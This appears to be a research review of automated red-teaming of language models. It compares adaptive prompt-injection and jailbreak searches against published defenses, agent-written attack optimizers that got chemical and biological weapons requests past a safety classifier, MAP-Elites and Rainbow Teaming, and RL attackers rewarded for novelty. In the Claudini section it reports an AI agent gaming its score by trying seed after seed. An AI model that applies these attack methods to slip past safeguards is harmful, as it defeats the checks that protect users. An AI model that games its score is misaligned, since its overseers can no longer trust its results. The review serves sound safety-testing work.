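Much of the current case for depth rests on a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task. Others train the model on known attacks, place a separate detector around it, or rely on a hidden check that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The researchers picked attacks for each defense from four families: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model proposing the changes, and human red-teaming. They allowed a large amount of computation because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how little computation that takes.

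Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Reinforcement learning broke a jailbreak defense called Circuit Breakers on every test request. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with the evolutionary search.

The table gives success rates on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, calendars and similar tools. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, the next four defenses are detectors, and MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task to see whether it takes the same actions.

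| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

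The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so a tester who relied on it would have learned nothing about how these systems differ. With Gemini, it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. PIGuard held up better than the other defenses under search, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Fixed test sets are misleading because the people who build defenses know what is in them. They often train or tune a defense on published attacks and then test it on similar ones, which shows little more than that the defense recognizes those attacks. Attackers also benefit from knowing how a defense works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defense and 95% of the time with a full one.

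However, the comparison with fixed attacks doesn't isolate the value of feedback. The fixed attacks used a single template, while the optimized attacks had up to 800 queries, and the first section showed how much the number of tries alone can affect success. On Gemini, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. A few dozen varied messages written without feedback might also have produced some of those successes.

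*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap of the same kind when it compared the best fixed attack on each of several defenses with the best adaptive one. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

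The newest results suggest that a larger budget for guided search still helps against strong models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon, which was also the strongest attacker. The attacker's success rate against it rose from 13% with 150 queries to 34% at the full budget. More depth doesn't make up for a poor attacker, though. The researchers also ran an earlier adaptive attack against a different Gemini model, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios. Changing the number of turns it could take did not seem to help, while their own optimizer broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries.

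Some defenses give an attacker no partial success to improve on. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues likewise left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, since most of their attacks could not work on such agents. Optimization finds weaknesses that exist, and a long failed search is stronger evidence of security for a code filter than for a model's own judgment.

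### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attacked, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The participants also needed fewer queries overall.

Human ingenuity partly explains this result, since the best participant who tried all 29 scenarios broke 75% of them. But the automated search beat the other two people who tried them all. The human total of 100% also combines the efforts of up to several hundred people on each scenario, whereas the search had one run. A group of people who each refine their own ideas searches both broadly and deeply.

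The researchers also expect several independent runs of their program to do much better than one, and extra queries to be more useful in parallel than in a longer sequence. The program's results varied a lot from run to run, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. On this evidence, a tester with 800 queries per scenario should probably divide them among several searches.

### Optimizing the optimizer

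All of these methods improve an attack using a fixed search procedure written by humans. *Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to write and revise the search algorithm itself. An agent starts with a library of more than 30 published methods and their scores, proposes a new algorithm, programs it and runs it on a fixed amount of computation. It then reads the result and tries again, and it can build on all its earlier attempts. The algorithms have white-box access to the target model, and their score is a loss like GCG's.

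In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its attack algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 47.5% of these past the safeguard. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

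More optimization on one goal isn't always better. The best published methods reduced the loss on the training request to between 0.01 and 0.03, but their losses on the new requests were 0.91 or higher. The agent's two algorithms reached losses of 0.30 and 0.13 on the training request and 0.37 and 0.23 on the new ones. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GCG in 2023. As the loss fell, the suffixes first worked better on other models and then worse, because the search had begun to exploit quirks of the models it was training on.

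In the other main experiment, the agents practiced forcing small models to produce random tokens, a task with no harmful content. The resulting algorithms then attacked MetaSecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version, which no agent had worked on. The best of them succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The tuning program ran 100 trials on each of 25 methods, but the agent beat the program's best result on the practice task by its sixth experiment. On Llama 2 7B, however, the two agent-written algorithms with the best average scores did worse than tuned GCG.

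The practice task is also a fairly clean test of how much gradient guidance helps. An adapted version of best-of-N in the library made random changes and kept each one only if it lowered the loss. With the same amount of computation, it ended with an average loss of 15.7 across five models, while untuned GCG reached 4.4. Using a gradient to choose which changes to try helped much more than only checking whether random changes had worked. However, random tokens are an extreme goal, and many harmful replies are much easier to elicit.

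The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. Without the library, the agent's best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with it. Claude Opus 4.6 and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently reached the same central idea, which the researchers suspect is a local optimum. In one run, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score, for instance by trying one random seed after another. Its training loss dropped sharply, but the new versions did not work on the held-out requests.

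Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) use a related design in *AutoRISE*. A coding agent receives an overall score and notes on individual examples, and edits programs that carry out whole attack strategies. On models the agent had not worked on, the average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing method.

### One way in or many

This evidence supports depth as a way to show that a target can be broken, but gives much weaker support for depth as a way to find out how many flaws the target has. GCG's 84 successes on 100 new requests all came from one reusable suffix and, like those of best-of-N jailbreaking, may amount to a single failure mode. PAIR's attacker had three alternative sets of instructions, and one set was enough by itself for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

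GCG's loss adds to the problem because it rewards replies that open by agreeing to the request, so every run searches for the same kind of failure, wherever it starts. The loss doesn't reward a reply that opens with a warning and then supplies the harmful content, or a confident falsehood in answer to an innocent question, which doesn't involve refusal at all. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker was narrow too, exploiting a single weakness in most of its attempts against defenses that train on known attacks. Their evolutionary search tried a wide range of approaches, but they noticed none that was new to the literature.

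A defender of depth can answer that a team can run several searches. Restarts help when runs produce different results, and some do. The two *Claudini* runs against the safeguard produced very different algorithms with similar success rates. Zou and colleagues found that their best single suffix worked on 34.5% of 388 requests to GPT-4, while at least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9%. They had set GPT-4 to give the same reply whenever a prompt was repeated, so the gain came from differences between the suffixes, not from random sampling.

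Changing what the search optimizes against can matter more than restarting it. When Zou and colleagues added two models from another family to the ones they optimized on, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, while success on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. The two searches evidently found attacks with different strengths. Testing finished attacks on other models can also help to sort them by how widely they work. Of the 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2 7B. The six that worked on Claude 3 Opus probably exploit a more widespread weakness than the rest do.

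These remedies restore some variety, but none of the experiments counted distinct failure modes, and four suffixes that work on different requests may still exploit the same weakness. Each remedy also leaves less budget for refining a single attack. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search already gave up some refinement for variety. It used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, to keep a stock of attacks sorted by length and by how much they differed from one another. In a few settings this worked better than evolving one undivided pool, even though the goal was only one successful attack per scenario.

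## The case for evolving a collection of different attacks

Keeping a varied collection of attacks can help even when a search needs only one success, probably because the best attack so far isn't always the best one to build on. A search that keeps only its best candidate discards messages that score badly but are a few changes away from working. Unguided sampling isn't limited to one idea, but it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. Quality-diversity search avoids both problems, and it produces a collection of attacks, which suits a tester who wants to list the different ways a target fails.

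### Rewarding novelty

The idea comes from research on evolving robots. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that a score measuring closeness to a goal can lead a search into a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, a tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move, but it doesn't free them, and they have to be pushed together first. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate positions stepping stones, and they call a problem deceptive if following the score leads the search away from them.

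Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards any behavior unlike what the search has already seen. The novelty of a candidate with behavior x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors μ₁ to μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k.

The neighbors come from the current candidates and from an archive of earlier ones that were novel when they appeared.

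Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, using two otherwise identical versions of a program. One rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. The other, called novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where few robots had finished before. In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3, which was no better than the 4 successes from choosing parents at random.

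The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers removed two of the maze's walls. A robot could then always be novel by wandering to a new spot outside, and novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the goal-driven search. Red teaming a language model is more like the open maze, because there are endless new messages that the model will answer harmlessly. A red team therefore has to reward attacks for succeeding as well as for being different.

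### One winner per category

MAP-Elites, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), rewards both breadth and depth. The user chooses a few features and divides each into ranges to form a grid of cells. The program places some random candidates in the grid, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, changes a copy of its candidate, and tests the result. The new candidate takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a weaker candidate. Because it competes only with the occupant of that cell, even a weak candidate survives if it is the first of its kind.

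Suppose, for example, that the tester of the support assistant sorts messages into a grid of nine cells by topic (orders, returns or discounts) and length (short, medium or long). The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 means the reply contains the discount code. Two searches start from the same short message about discounts, whose reply scores 4. One search uses the grid. The other always changes its best message and keeps the new version only if its reply scores higher.

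| Attempt | Parent in the grid (score) | Child in the grid (score) | Effect on the grid | Single-winner search: child's score | Single-winner search: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discounts, short (4) | Discounts, medium (2) | Fills an empty cell | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Discounts, medium (2) | Returns, medium (3) | Fills an empty cell | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Returns, medium (3) | Returns, long (6) | Fills an empty cell | 3 | 5 |
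| 4 | Discounts, short (4) | Discounts, short (5) | Replaces the 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | Returns, long (6) | Orders, long (1) | Fills an empty cell | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | Discounts, short (5) | Discounts, short (3) | None | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | Returns, long (6) | Returns, long (10) | Replaces the 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | Returns, long (10) | Discounts, long (10) | Fills an empty cell | 4 | 5 |

After eight attempts, the grid looks like this:

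| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | empty | empty | 1 |
| Returns | empty | 3 | 10 |
| Discounts | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The single-winner search still has one short message about discounts, with a score of 5. The first message to extract the code descends from messages that scored 2 and 3, both of which the single-winner search would have discarded. These scores are invented so that success requires keeping weak messages. If small changes to the short message had steadily raised its score, the single-winner search would probably have finished first, because it doesn't try to improve weak messages.

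Six of the nine cells contain a message, but only two contain a successful attack. Papers on quality-diversity search usually use "coverage" for the share of cells that are filled, so a paper can report 67% coverage when the attacks worked in only 22% of the cells.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with ordinary evolution, random sampling and a variant of novelty search, giving each method the same number of evaluations to search for small pattern-recognizing networks. MAP-Elites filled the most cells and also found the best single network. Random sampling filled the second most, ahead of ordinary evolution and the novelty search variant. The ancestors of four final MAP-Elites networks were spread across distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if stepping stones matter. Mouret and Clune describe these experiments as preliminary. In a second test, on simulated soft robots, the best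 robot MAP-Elites found was not significantly better than those found by the other methods.

### Language models as mutator and judge

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main grid crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, for 100 cells.

Random edits would turn most prompts into nonsense, so a 70-billion-parameter language model, the mutator, makes the changes. The program picks a parent prompt from the archive and separately picks a cell for the child, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. The mutator rewrites the parent once to fit the new risk category and again to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program drops it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's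 current prompt produced. Whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

The judge compares replies because scores turned out to be easy to exploit. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with a safety classifier's score in one test, the archive soon reached the maximum score and almost stopped changing. Its attacks scored higher than the standard version's on that classifier but lower on GPT-4's evaluation, which was not used in the search.

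After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are not comparable with the success rates of GCG or PAIR because they cover only the prompts left in the archive, each of which has already beaten its rivals for a cell, rather than all attempts made during the search. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method was used to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

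### What the archive adds

A capable mutator might fill most of the grid without evolution, by writing a new prompt for each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running their full method and two reduced versions against Llama 2-chat 7B for 2,000 iterations each. One reduced version wrote every prompt from scratch. The other improved prompts only within their own cells, so a discovery in one cell could not help another. The full method had a higher success rate than either. This is the paper's best evidence for the value of stepping stones, because the three versions differed mainly in which earlier prompts they could build on.

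A second experiment suggests how much the archive contributes. The program looked for trivia questions that a small model got wrong and a larger model got right, and sorted them into cells by topic, question word and length. The full method filled 97% of the cells. Writing questions from scratch filled 90%, and the cells it missed were mainly for short questions. The average score was 0.91 with the archive and 0.79 without it. Reusing earlier questions clearly helped, but most cells could be filled without it.

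The paper's comparison with PAIR is harder to interpret. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful requests with Rainbow Teaming and 2,000 with PAIR, using the same model to write both sets. Rainbow Teaming's prompts succeeded on 41 of the requests and PAIR's on 11 according to one classifier, and on 7 and 1 according to another. But the two methods didn't have the same number of attempts or the same computing power, so the comparison doesn't show which finds more with equal resources. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes far more computation than simpler attacks and is less likely to produce a prompt for one specific behavior, so a tester with a single goal would have little reason to choose it.

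### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use four trained attackers instead of a mutator. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and each attacker is responsible for some of the styles. At each training step, the program names a risk category c and a style s, and an attacker writes a prompt x to match. Its reward is

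r(c, s, x) = the average over replies y of p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y).

The reward is the product of the probabilities that judges assign to the requested category, the requested style, and the reply being unsafe. A harmful reply that belongs in a different cell, meaning another combination of category and style, receives little reward, which removes the incentive to repeat one successful attack in every cell. Some of the training examples come from an archive that holds several prompts per cell. Every 400 steps, the program redistributes the styles among the attackers according to which ones each attacker writes most often.

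The table shows the share of cells filled, followed by the QD-score, which is the sum of the judge's harm scores over the archive. With 154 cells, the highest possible QD-score is 154. REINFORCE is a standard training method that here rewards only harmful replies, not variety. GFlowNets trains an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so it doesn't settle on a single best one.

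| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32 | 66%, 53 | 46%, 60 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64 | 58%, 64 | 68%, 81 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80 | 75%, 77 | 80%, 101 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%, 102 | 98%, 94 | 98%, 130 |

The three trained methods used the same number of evaluations and training steps. Rainbow Teaming used the same grid, targets and judges, but Wang and colleagues do not describe its budget as equal. It also started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers first learned from prompts that PAIR had improved. Its low numbers are therefore weak evidence that evolving prompts is worse than training attackers.

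The new method's lead over GFlowNets comes from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, both methods average about 0.7 per filled cell (the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells). The new method's average is slightly lower than GFlowNets' on Gemma and slightly higher on Qwen.

The test also favors the new method, which was trained on the same grid used to score it, while the other trained methods were not given the categories. Knowing the categories explains a good part of the lead. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single attacker to write for a named cell, without any reinforcement learning, it filled 75% to 83% of the grid, at least as much as GFlowNets on every target. The ranking stayed the same when a different model relabeled the styles. Using eight attackers instead of two hardly changed the share of cells filled on Gemma, so dividing the work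 among specialists seems to matter less than specifying which cell each attack should fill.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) evolves recipes for attacks. Each recipe specifies a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding and a persona, and the program assembles a message from it. Every change to a recipe produces a usable message, and a developer can see at once which combination worked. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges.

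With 30 recipes per generation and up to 30 generations, the search filled 36 of the cells and stopped finding new ones after about 20 generations. Two of the six strategies worked on GPT-4o-mini and two worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only one worked on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied, and its best score on every strategy was the one for an ambiguous reply. Because candidates tied at that score, the search had no partial success to build on, which is the same problem optimizers face.

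The study didn't compare evolution with any other search method, so it can't show that evolution was needed. There are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, and 900 attempts would be enough to try each one 25 times. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can step directly through the cells, because it could search them all. Damianakis and Psounis's program does something close to this when it works through its catalogue of injections. The judge was also crude. It looked for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimated from 50 replies that it misclassified about 12%. The recipes contained a generic placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, so the results may not carry over to real requests.

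### Failures that the grid omits

People choose the features of the grid, and the search can't reveal a pattern in a feature they left out. Suppose the support assistant leaks its code only to customers who write in French. A grid of topics and lengths doesn't record language. A French message might enter the archive by luck, but any higher-scoring English message in the same cell would replace it. Samvelyan et al. and Mouret and Clune both list fixed categories as a limitation of their methods.

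One response is to let the program redraw the cells as it goes. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive in which each cell has a center instead of fixed borders. If a new candidate's behavior is farther from every center than the two closest centers are from each other, it becomes the center of a new cell, and the program removes one of those two. The number of cells stays the same, but they spread out to wherever new behavior appears. The researchers tested this in Pong and two chasing games, not on language models. People still decide what the program measures about each candidate, so this method would find the French pattern only if someone had thought to measure language.

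In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Shelar and Desell have the program sort prompts into species by similarity, instead of placing them in a grid, and use the species to choose parents. They compared two measures of similarity. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the other has a language model judge whether two prompts imply each other. They also compared two grouping rules. The first gathers prompts around a leader. The second links close neighbors, so a chain of small steps can put two very different prompts in the same species.

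The four combinations and a version without species each had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. The table gives medians at the end of the runs. The score is the average harm rating, from 0 to 1, of a run's 50 best prompts.

| Grouping rule | Similarity measure | Species | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Embeddings | 89 | 0.69 |
| Leader | Implication | 60.5 | 0.63 |
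| Linked neighbors | Embeddings | 55 | 0.80 |
| Linked neighbors | Implication | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | None | None | 0.60 |

The budgets were equal, but the results varied too much between runs to support a ranking. The 95% intervals for the difference between the two grouping rules were −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. The lead over the version without species is probably uncertain too. In every setting, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

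The two settings that tied at 0.80 produced very different collections, a difference not visible in the scores alone. With embeddings, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With implication, nearly all grouped prompts ended up in one species. Another 70 prompts scored above 0.9 but belonged to no species. They covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting prompt.

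Automatic categories therefore still depend on someone's choice of what counts as similar. Lehman and Stanley's maze results also depended on this choice. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search treated robots in quite different places as similar and solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. But it solved the maze consistently when they recorded only which quarter of the map each robot ended in. A coarse description did little harm as long as it preserved the differences that led to the exit.

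### One weakness in several cells

Attacks in different cells may exploit the same weakness. In the example with the support assistant, the long message about discounts evolved from the long message about returns, and both may leak the code for the same reason.

Samvelyan and colleagues showed how easily this happens by switching off the filter that drops child prompts too similar to their parents. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording across the archive, measured by self-BLEU, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had found a few effective prompts and reused them, nearly unchanged, in many cells. The filter reduces this copying, but it compares only wording, so it lets through prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words.

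A defender of the method can reply that the repetition is informative. If nearly the same prompt works in 40 cells, the developer has learned that the failure doesn't depend on the risk category. The 40 successes should still count as one finding.

The opposite error, in which two weaknesses fall into the same cell, is harder to notice because standard MAP-Elites keeps only the attack with the higher score. Storing several prompts per cell, as Wang and colleagues do during training, makes the search more likely to keep an attack for each weakness.

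### Less effort per cell

Every feature added to a grid multiplies the number of cells. Mitra's 900 attempts over 216 cells come to about four each. Mouret and Clune saw the drawback of a large grid in their test on soft robots, which used more than 16,000 cells. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled far more cells than ordinary evolution did, but its robots fell further short of the best known design for their cell. They expected longer runs to close the gap but had not tested this.

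They also describe a version of the program that starts with a few large cells and divides them later, so that it searches the whole space roughly before going into detail. Rainbow Teaming saves effort differently, by aiming most of its new prompts at the weakest cells.

The best reply to the objection is that cells don't have to rely on their own attempts, because a good candidate in one cell is a starting point for others. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did. Rainbow Teaming outperformed the version confined to single cells, which suggests that sharing candidates also helps with language models. This works only if attacks carry over from one category to another, which a tester can't know in advance.

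Using few cells is safer when the query budget is small. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario. Dividing those among Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells would give each cell eight queries, fewer than their median successful search on Gemini needed. With a grid of 20 cells, each would get 40 queries.

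## The case for training an attacker and rewarding variety

An evolutionary search spends its queries on one target, and a tester with a new target or a new goal has to pay for most of the search again. Training an attacker moves most of that expense to the start. If training costs C, an attack from the trained model costs a, and an equally good attack from a search costs s, training is cheaper once the tester needs more than

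C / (s − a)

attacks. Suppose training costs $1,000, a search costs 50 cents per attack and the trained model costs 1 cent. Training then pays for itself after about 2,040 attacks.

A trained attacker can use far fewer tokens and much less time per attack than an untrained one. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages for a conversation at once. Each attack took 666 tokens and 0.05 seconds, compared with 26,536 tokens and 2.6 seconds for Crescendo, in which an untrained attacker builds each message on the target's last reply. These figures exclude the tokens and time used for training.

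The argument also requires the attacker to work on goals and targets it didn't train on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on one set of goals, each described in plain language, and tested it on another. It succeeded on the new goals more often than it had before training, according to detectors not used in the training. Song and colleagues tested new targets. They trained their attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B, but with ten attacks per goal it broke Claude Opus 4.6 on 52.8% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo. The attacker's lead was larger on another benchmark, 71% to 36%, but four-fifths of those goals had been in its training data.

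### Why a reward for success narrows the attacker

The simplest reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose three messages exploit different weaknesses in the support assistant and extract the discount code 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the attacker sends them with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its expected reward is

0.9q₁ + 0.8q₂ + 0.7q₃.

The highest possible value is 0.9, and the attacker reaches it only by always sending the first message. Each attempt it moves to the second message brings 0.1 less reward on average, even though that message works four times out of five. In 100 attempts, the best attacker by this measure gets 90 successes from one weakness. An attacker that used the three messages equally would get 80 successes and expose all three weaknesses, but successful training under this reward would push it toward mode collapse instead.

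Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) add in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that this reward doesn't encourage an attacker to look for new attacks. Even if all three messages worked equally well, training would reinforce whichever one the attacker found first.

The usual first remedy, which Perez and colleagues tried in 2022, is to penalize the attacker for drifting from its initial model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the best attacker under such a penalty. It writes message x with probability proportional to

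p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is the initial model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the message's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. If the initial model writes the three messages equally often, a penalty of 0.1 leads to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. With a penalty of 0.02, the first message gets more than 99%. A strong penalty preserves variety by keeping the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking, and Hong and colleagues found that it greatly reduced success.

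### How fast the narrowing happens

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, from November 2026, tracks the loss of variety through three training runs. The experiment was meant to reproduce a result that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year. A 14-billion-parameter attacker received a reward only for success, while a smaller target model learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each run updated the attacker 24 times and the target 12 times. After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside its training data. The measure of variety was the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker.

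By the end, variety had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value. Success against the original target had risen from at most 4% of goals on the first attack to between 58% and 85%. With eight attacks per goal, the attacker broke the target on every goal, so a tester who looked only at ASR@8 would have seen a perfect score.

Variety sometimes rose before it declined. In one run, it reached 1.41 times its starting value after the first update and stayed above the starting value for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 times the starting value after the second update. A short trial could therefore have suggested that training makes an attacker more varied. In all three runs, variety first fell below 0.75 times its starting value between updates 10 and 12.

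One family of attacks grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training. This shift doesn't explain all of the narrowing. In one run, four families each made up 17% to 32% of the final successes, but variety still fell as far as in the other runs because the attacks within each family became more alike.

Some of the measured decline in variety comes from attacks getting longer during training, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length puts the final variety at about 0.70 instead of 0.62. The decision to end training early, partly for budget reasons, also came after the decline was visible, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

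In a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether variety fell because the target's own training left the attacker with fewer attacks that worked. Tava compared a run in which the target kept learning with one in which it never changed. After 12 updates, variety was 0.89 with the learning target and 0.50 with the fixed one. After 24, it was 0.55 and 0.52. The target's learning seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. In a third run, in which the attacker learned at half the speed, variety ended at 0.71.

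The records suggest that the reward caused the narrowing instead. In the first round, successful attacks were already more alike than the full set of attacks, so an attacker that imitates its successes will become less varied. By the last four rounds with the learning target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. This resembles the three-message example, where an advantage of ten percentage points was enough to crowd out an alternative that usually worked.

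Each version had only one run, and the first two already differed noticeably after two updates, while their setups were still identical. Tava also never changed the reward, so the study doesn't show that a different reward would have preserved variety.

### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues add three bonuses to the attacker's usual reward for success minus the penalty for drifting. One bonus is for randomness and two are for novelty. The first novelty bonus falls as a message's wording overlaps more with earlier messages, and the second falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. Randomness alone isn't enough because an attacker can choose at random from a small set of old attacks forever, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks each time the attacker repeats itself.

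Suppose the attacker chooses among the three messages and loses half a point times the share of recent attempts that used the same message. A message with success rate r and share q then scores r − 0.5q on average. The attacker has no reason to change its mix once all three messages score the same, which happens at shares of 53%, 33% and 13%. It then gets 84 successes in 100 attempts instead of 90, but exposes all three weaknesses.

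In Hong and colleagues' first test, the attacker added a few words to the start of a movie review to make a small language model continue it with toxic text. The attacker trained with novelty bonuses drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its inputs were much more varied. Against instruction-following models, it also drew more toxic replies, probably because exploring led it to better attacks. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's replies did not produce varied attacks, because an attacker can get varied replies by reusing messages.

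In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the embedding bonus, which compares each new message with all earlier ones and averages the results. After 10,000 messages, one more changes the average by about a hundredth of a percent, so an attacker that finds one very unusual message can repeat it many times and still get almost the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each message only with its k nearest neighbors, much as Lehman and Stanley did with robots. After k repeats, all the nearest neighbors are copies and the bonus is at its minimum.

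Zhao and colleagues also stop maximizing success. The attacker must keep its average harm score above a threshold and is otherwise trained only for variety. The program puts more weight on harm when the average is too low and less when it is high enough. They argue that the difference between a score of 0.96 and one of 0.83 means little, because the judge is imperfect and a developer would want to know about both failures. With a threshold of 0.7, an attacker that used the three messages equally would pass with an average of 0.8, and training would not push it toward the first message.

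Because the threshold applies to the average, it also allows some attempts to fail. The same attacker could use one attempt in eight on novel messages that never work and still average 0.7. Zhao and colleagues report that their method produced more varied attacks than Hong and colleagues' at several levels of success. Their method also kept its success rate on more resistant targets, where the older method's rate fell steeply because its weights were fixed.

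### Sampling in proportion to reward

GFlowNets, which did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison, sample messages in proportion to their reward, so the three messages would get 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2% of the attempts. The common version trains the attacker to reduce the loss

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing message x, R(x) is the reward and Z is the total reward of all possible messages. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible messages, so the program has to estimate Z as it goes, and a poor estimate can make training unstable.

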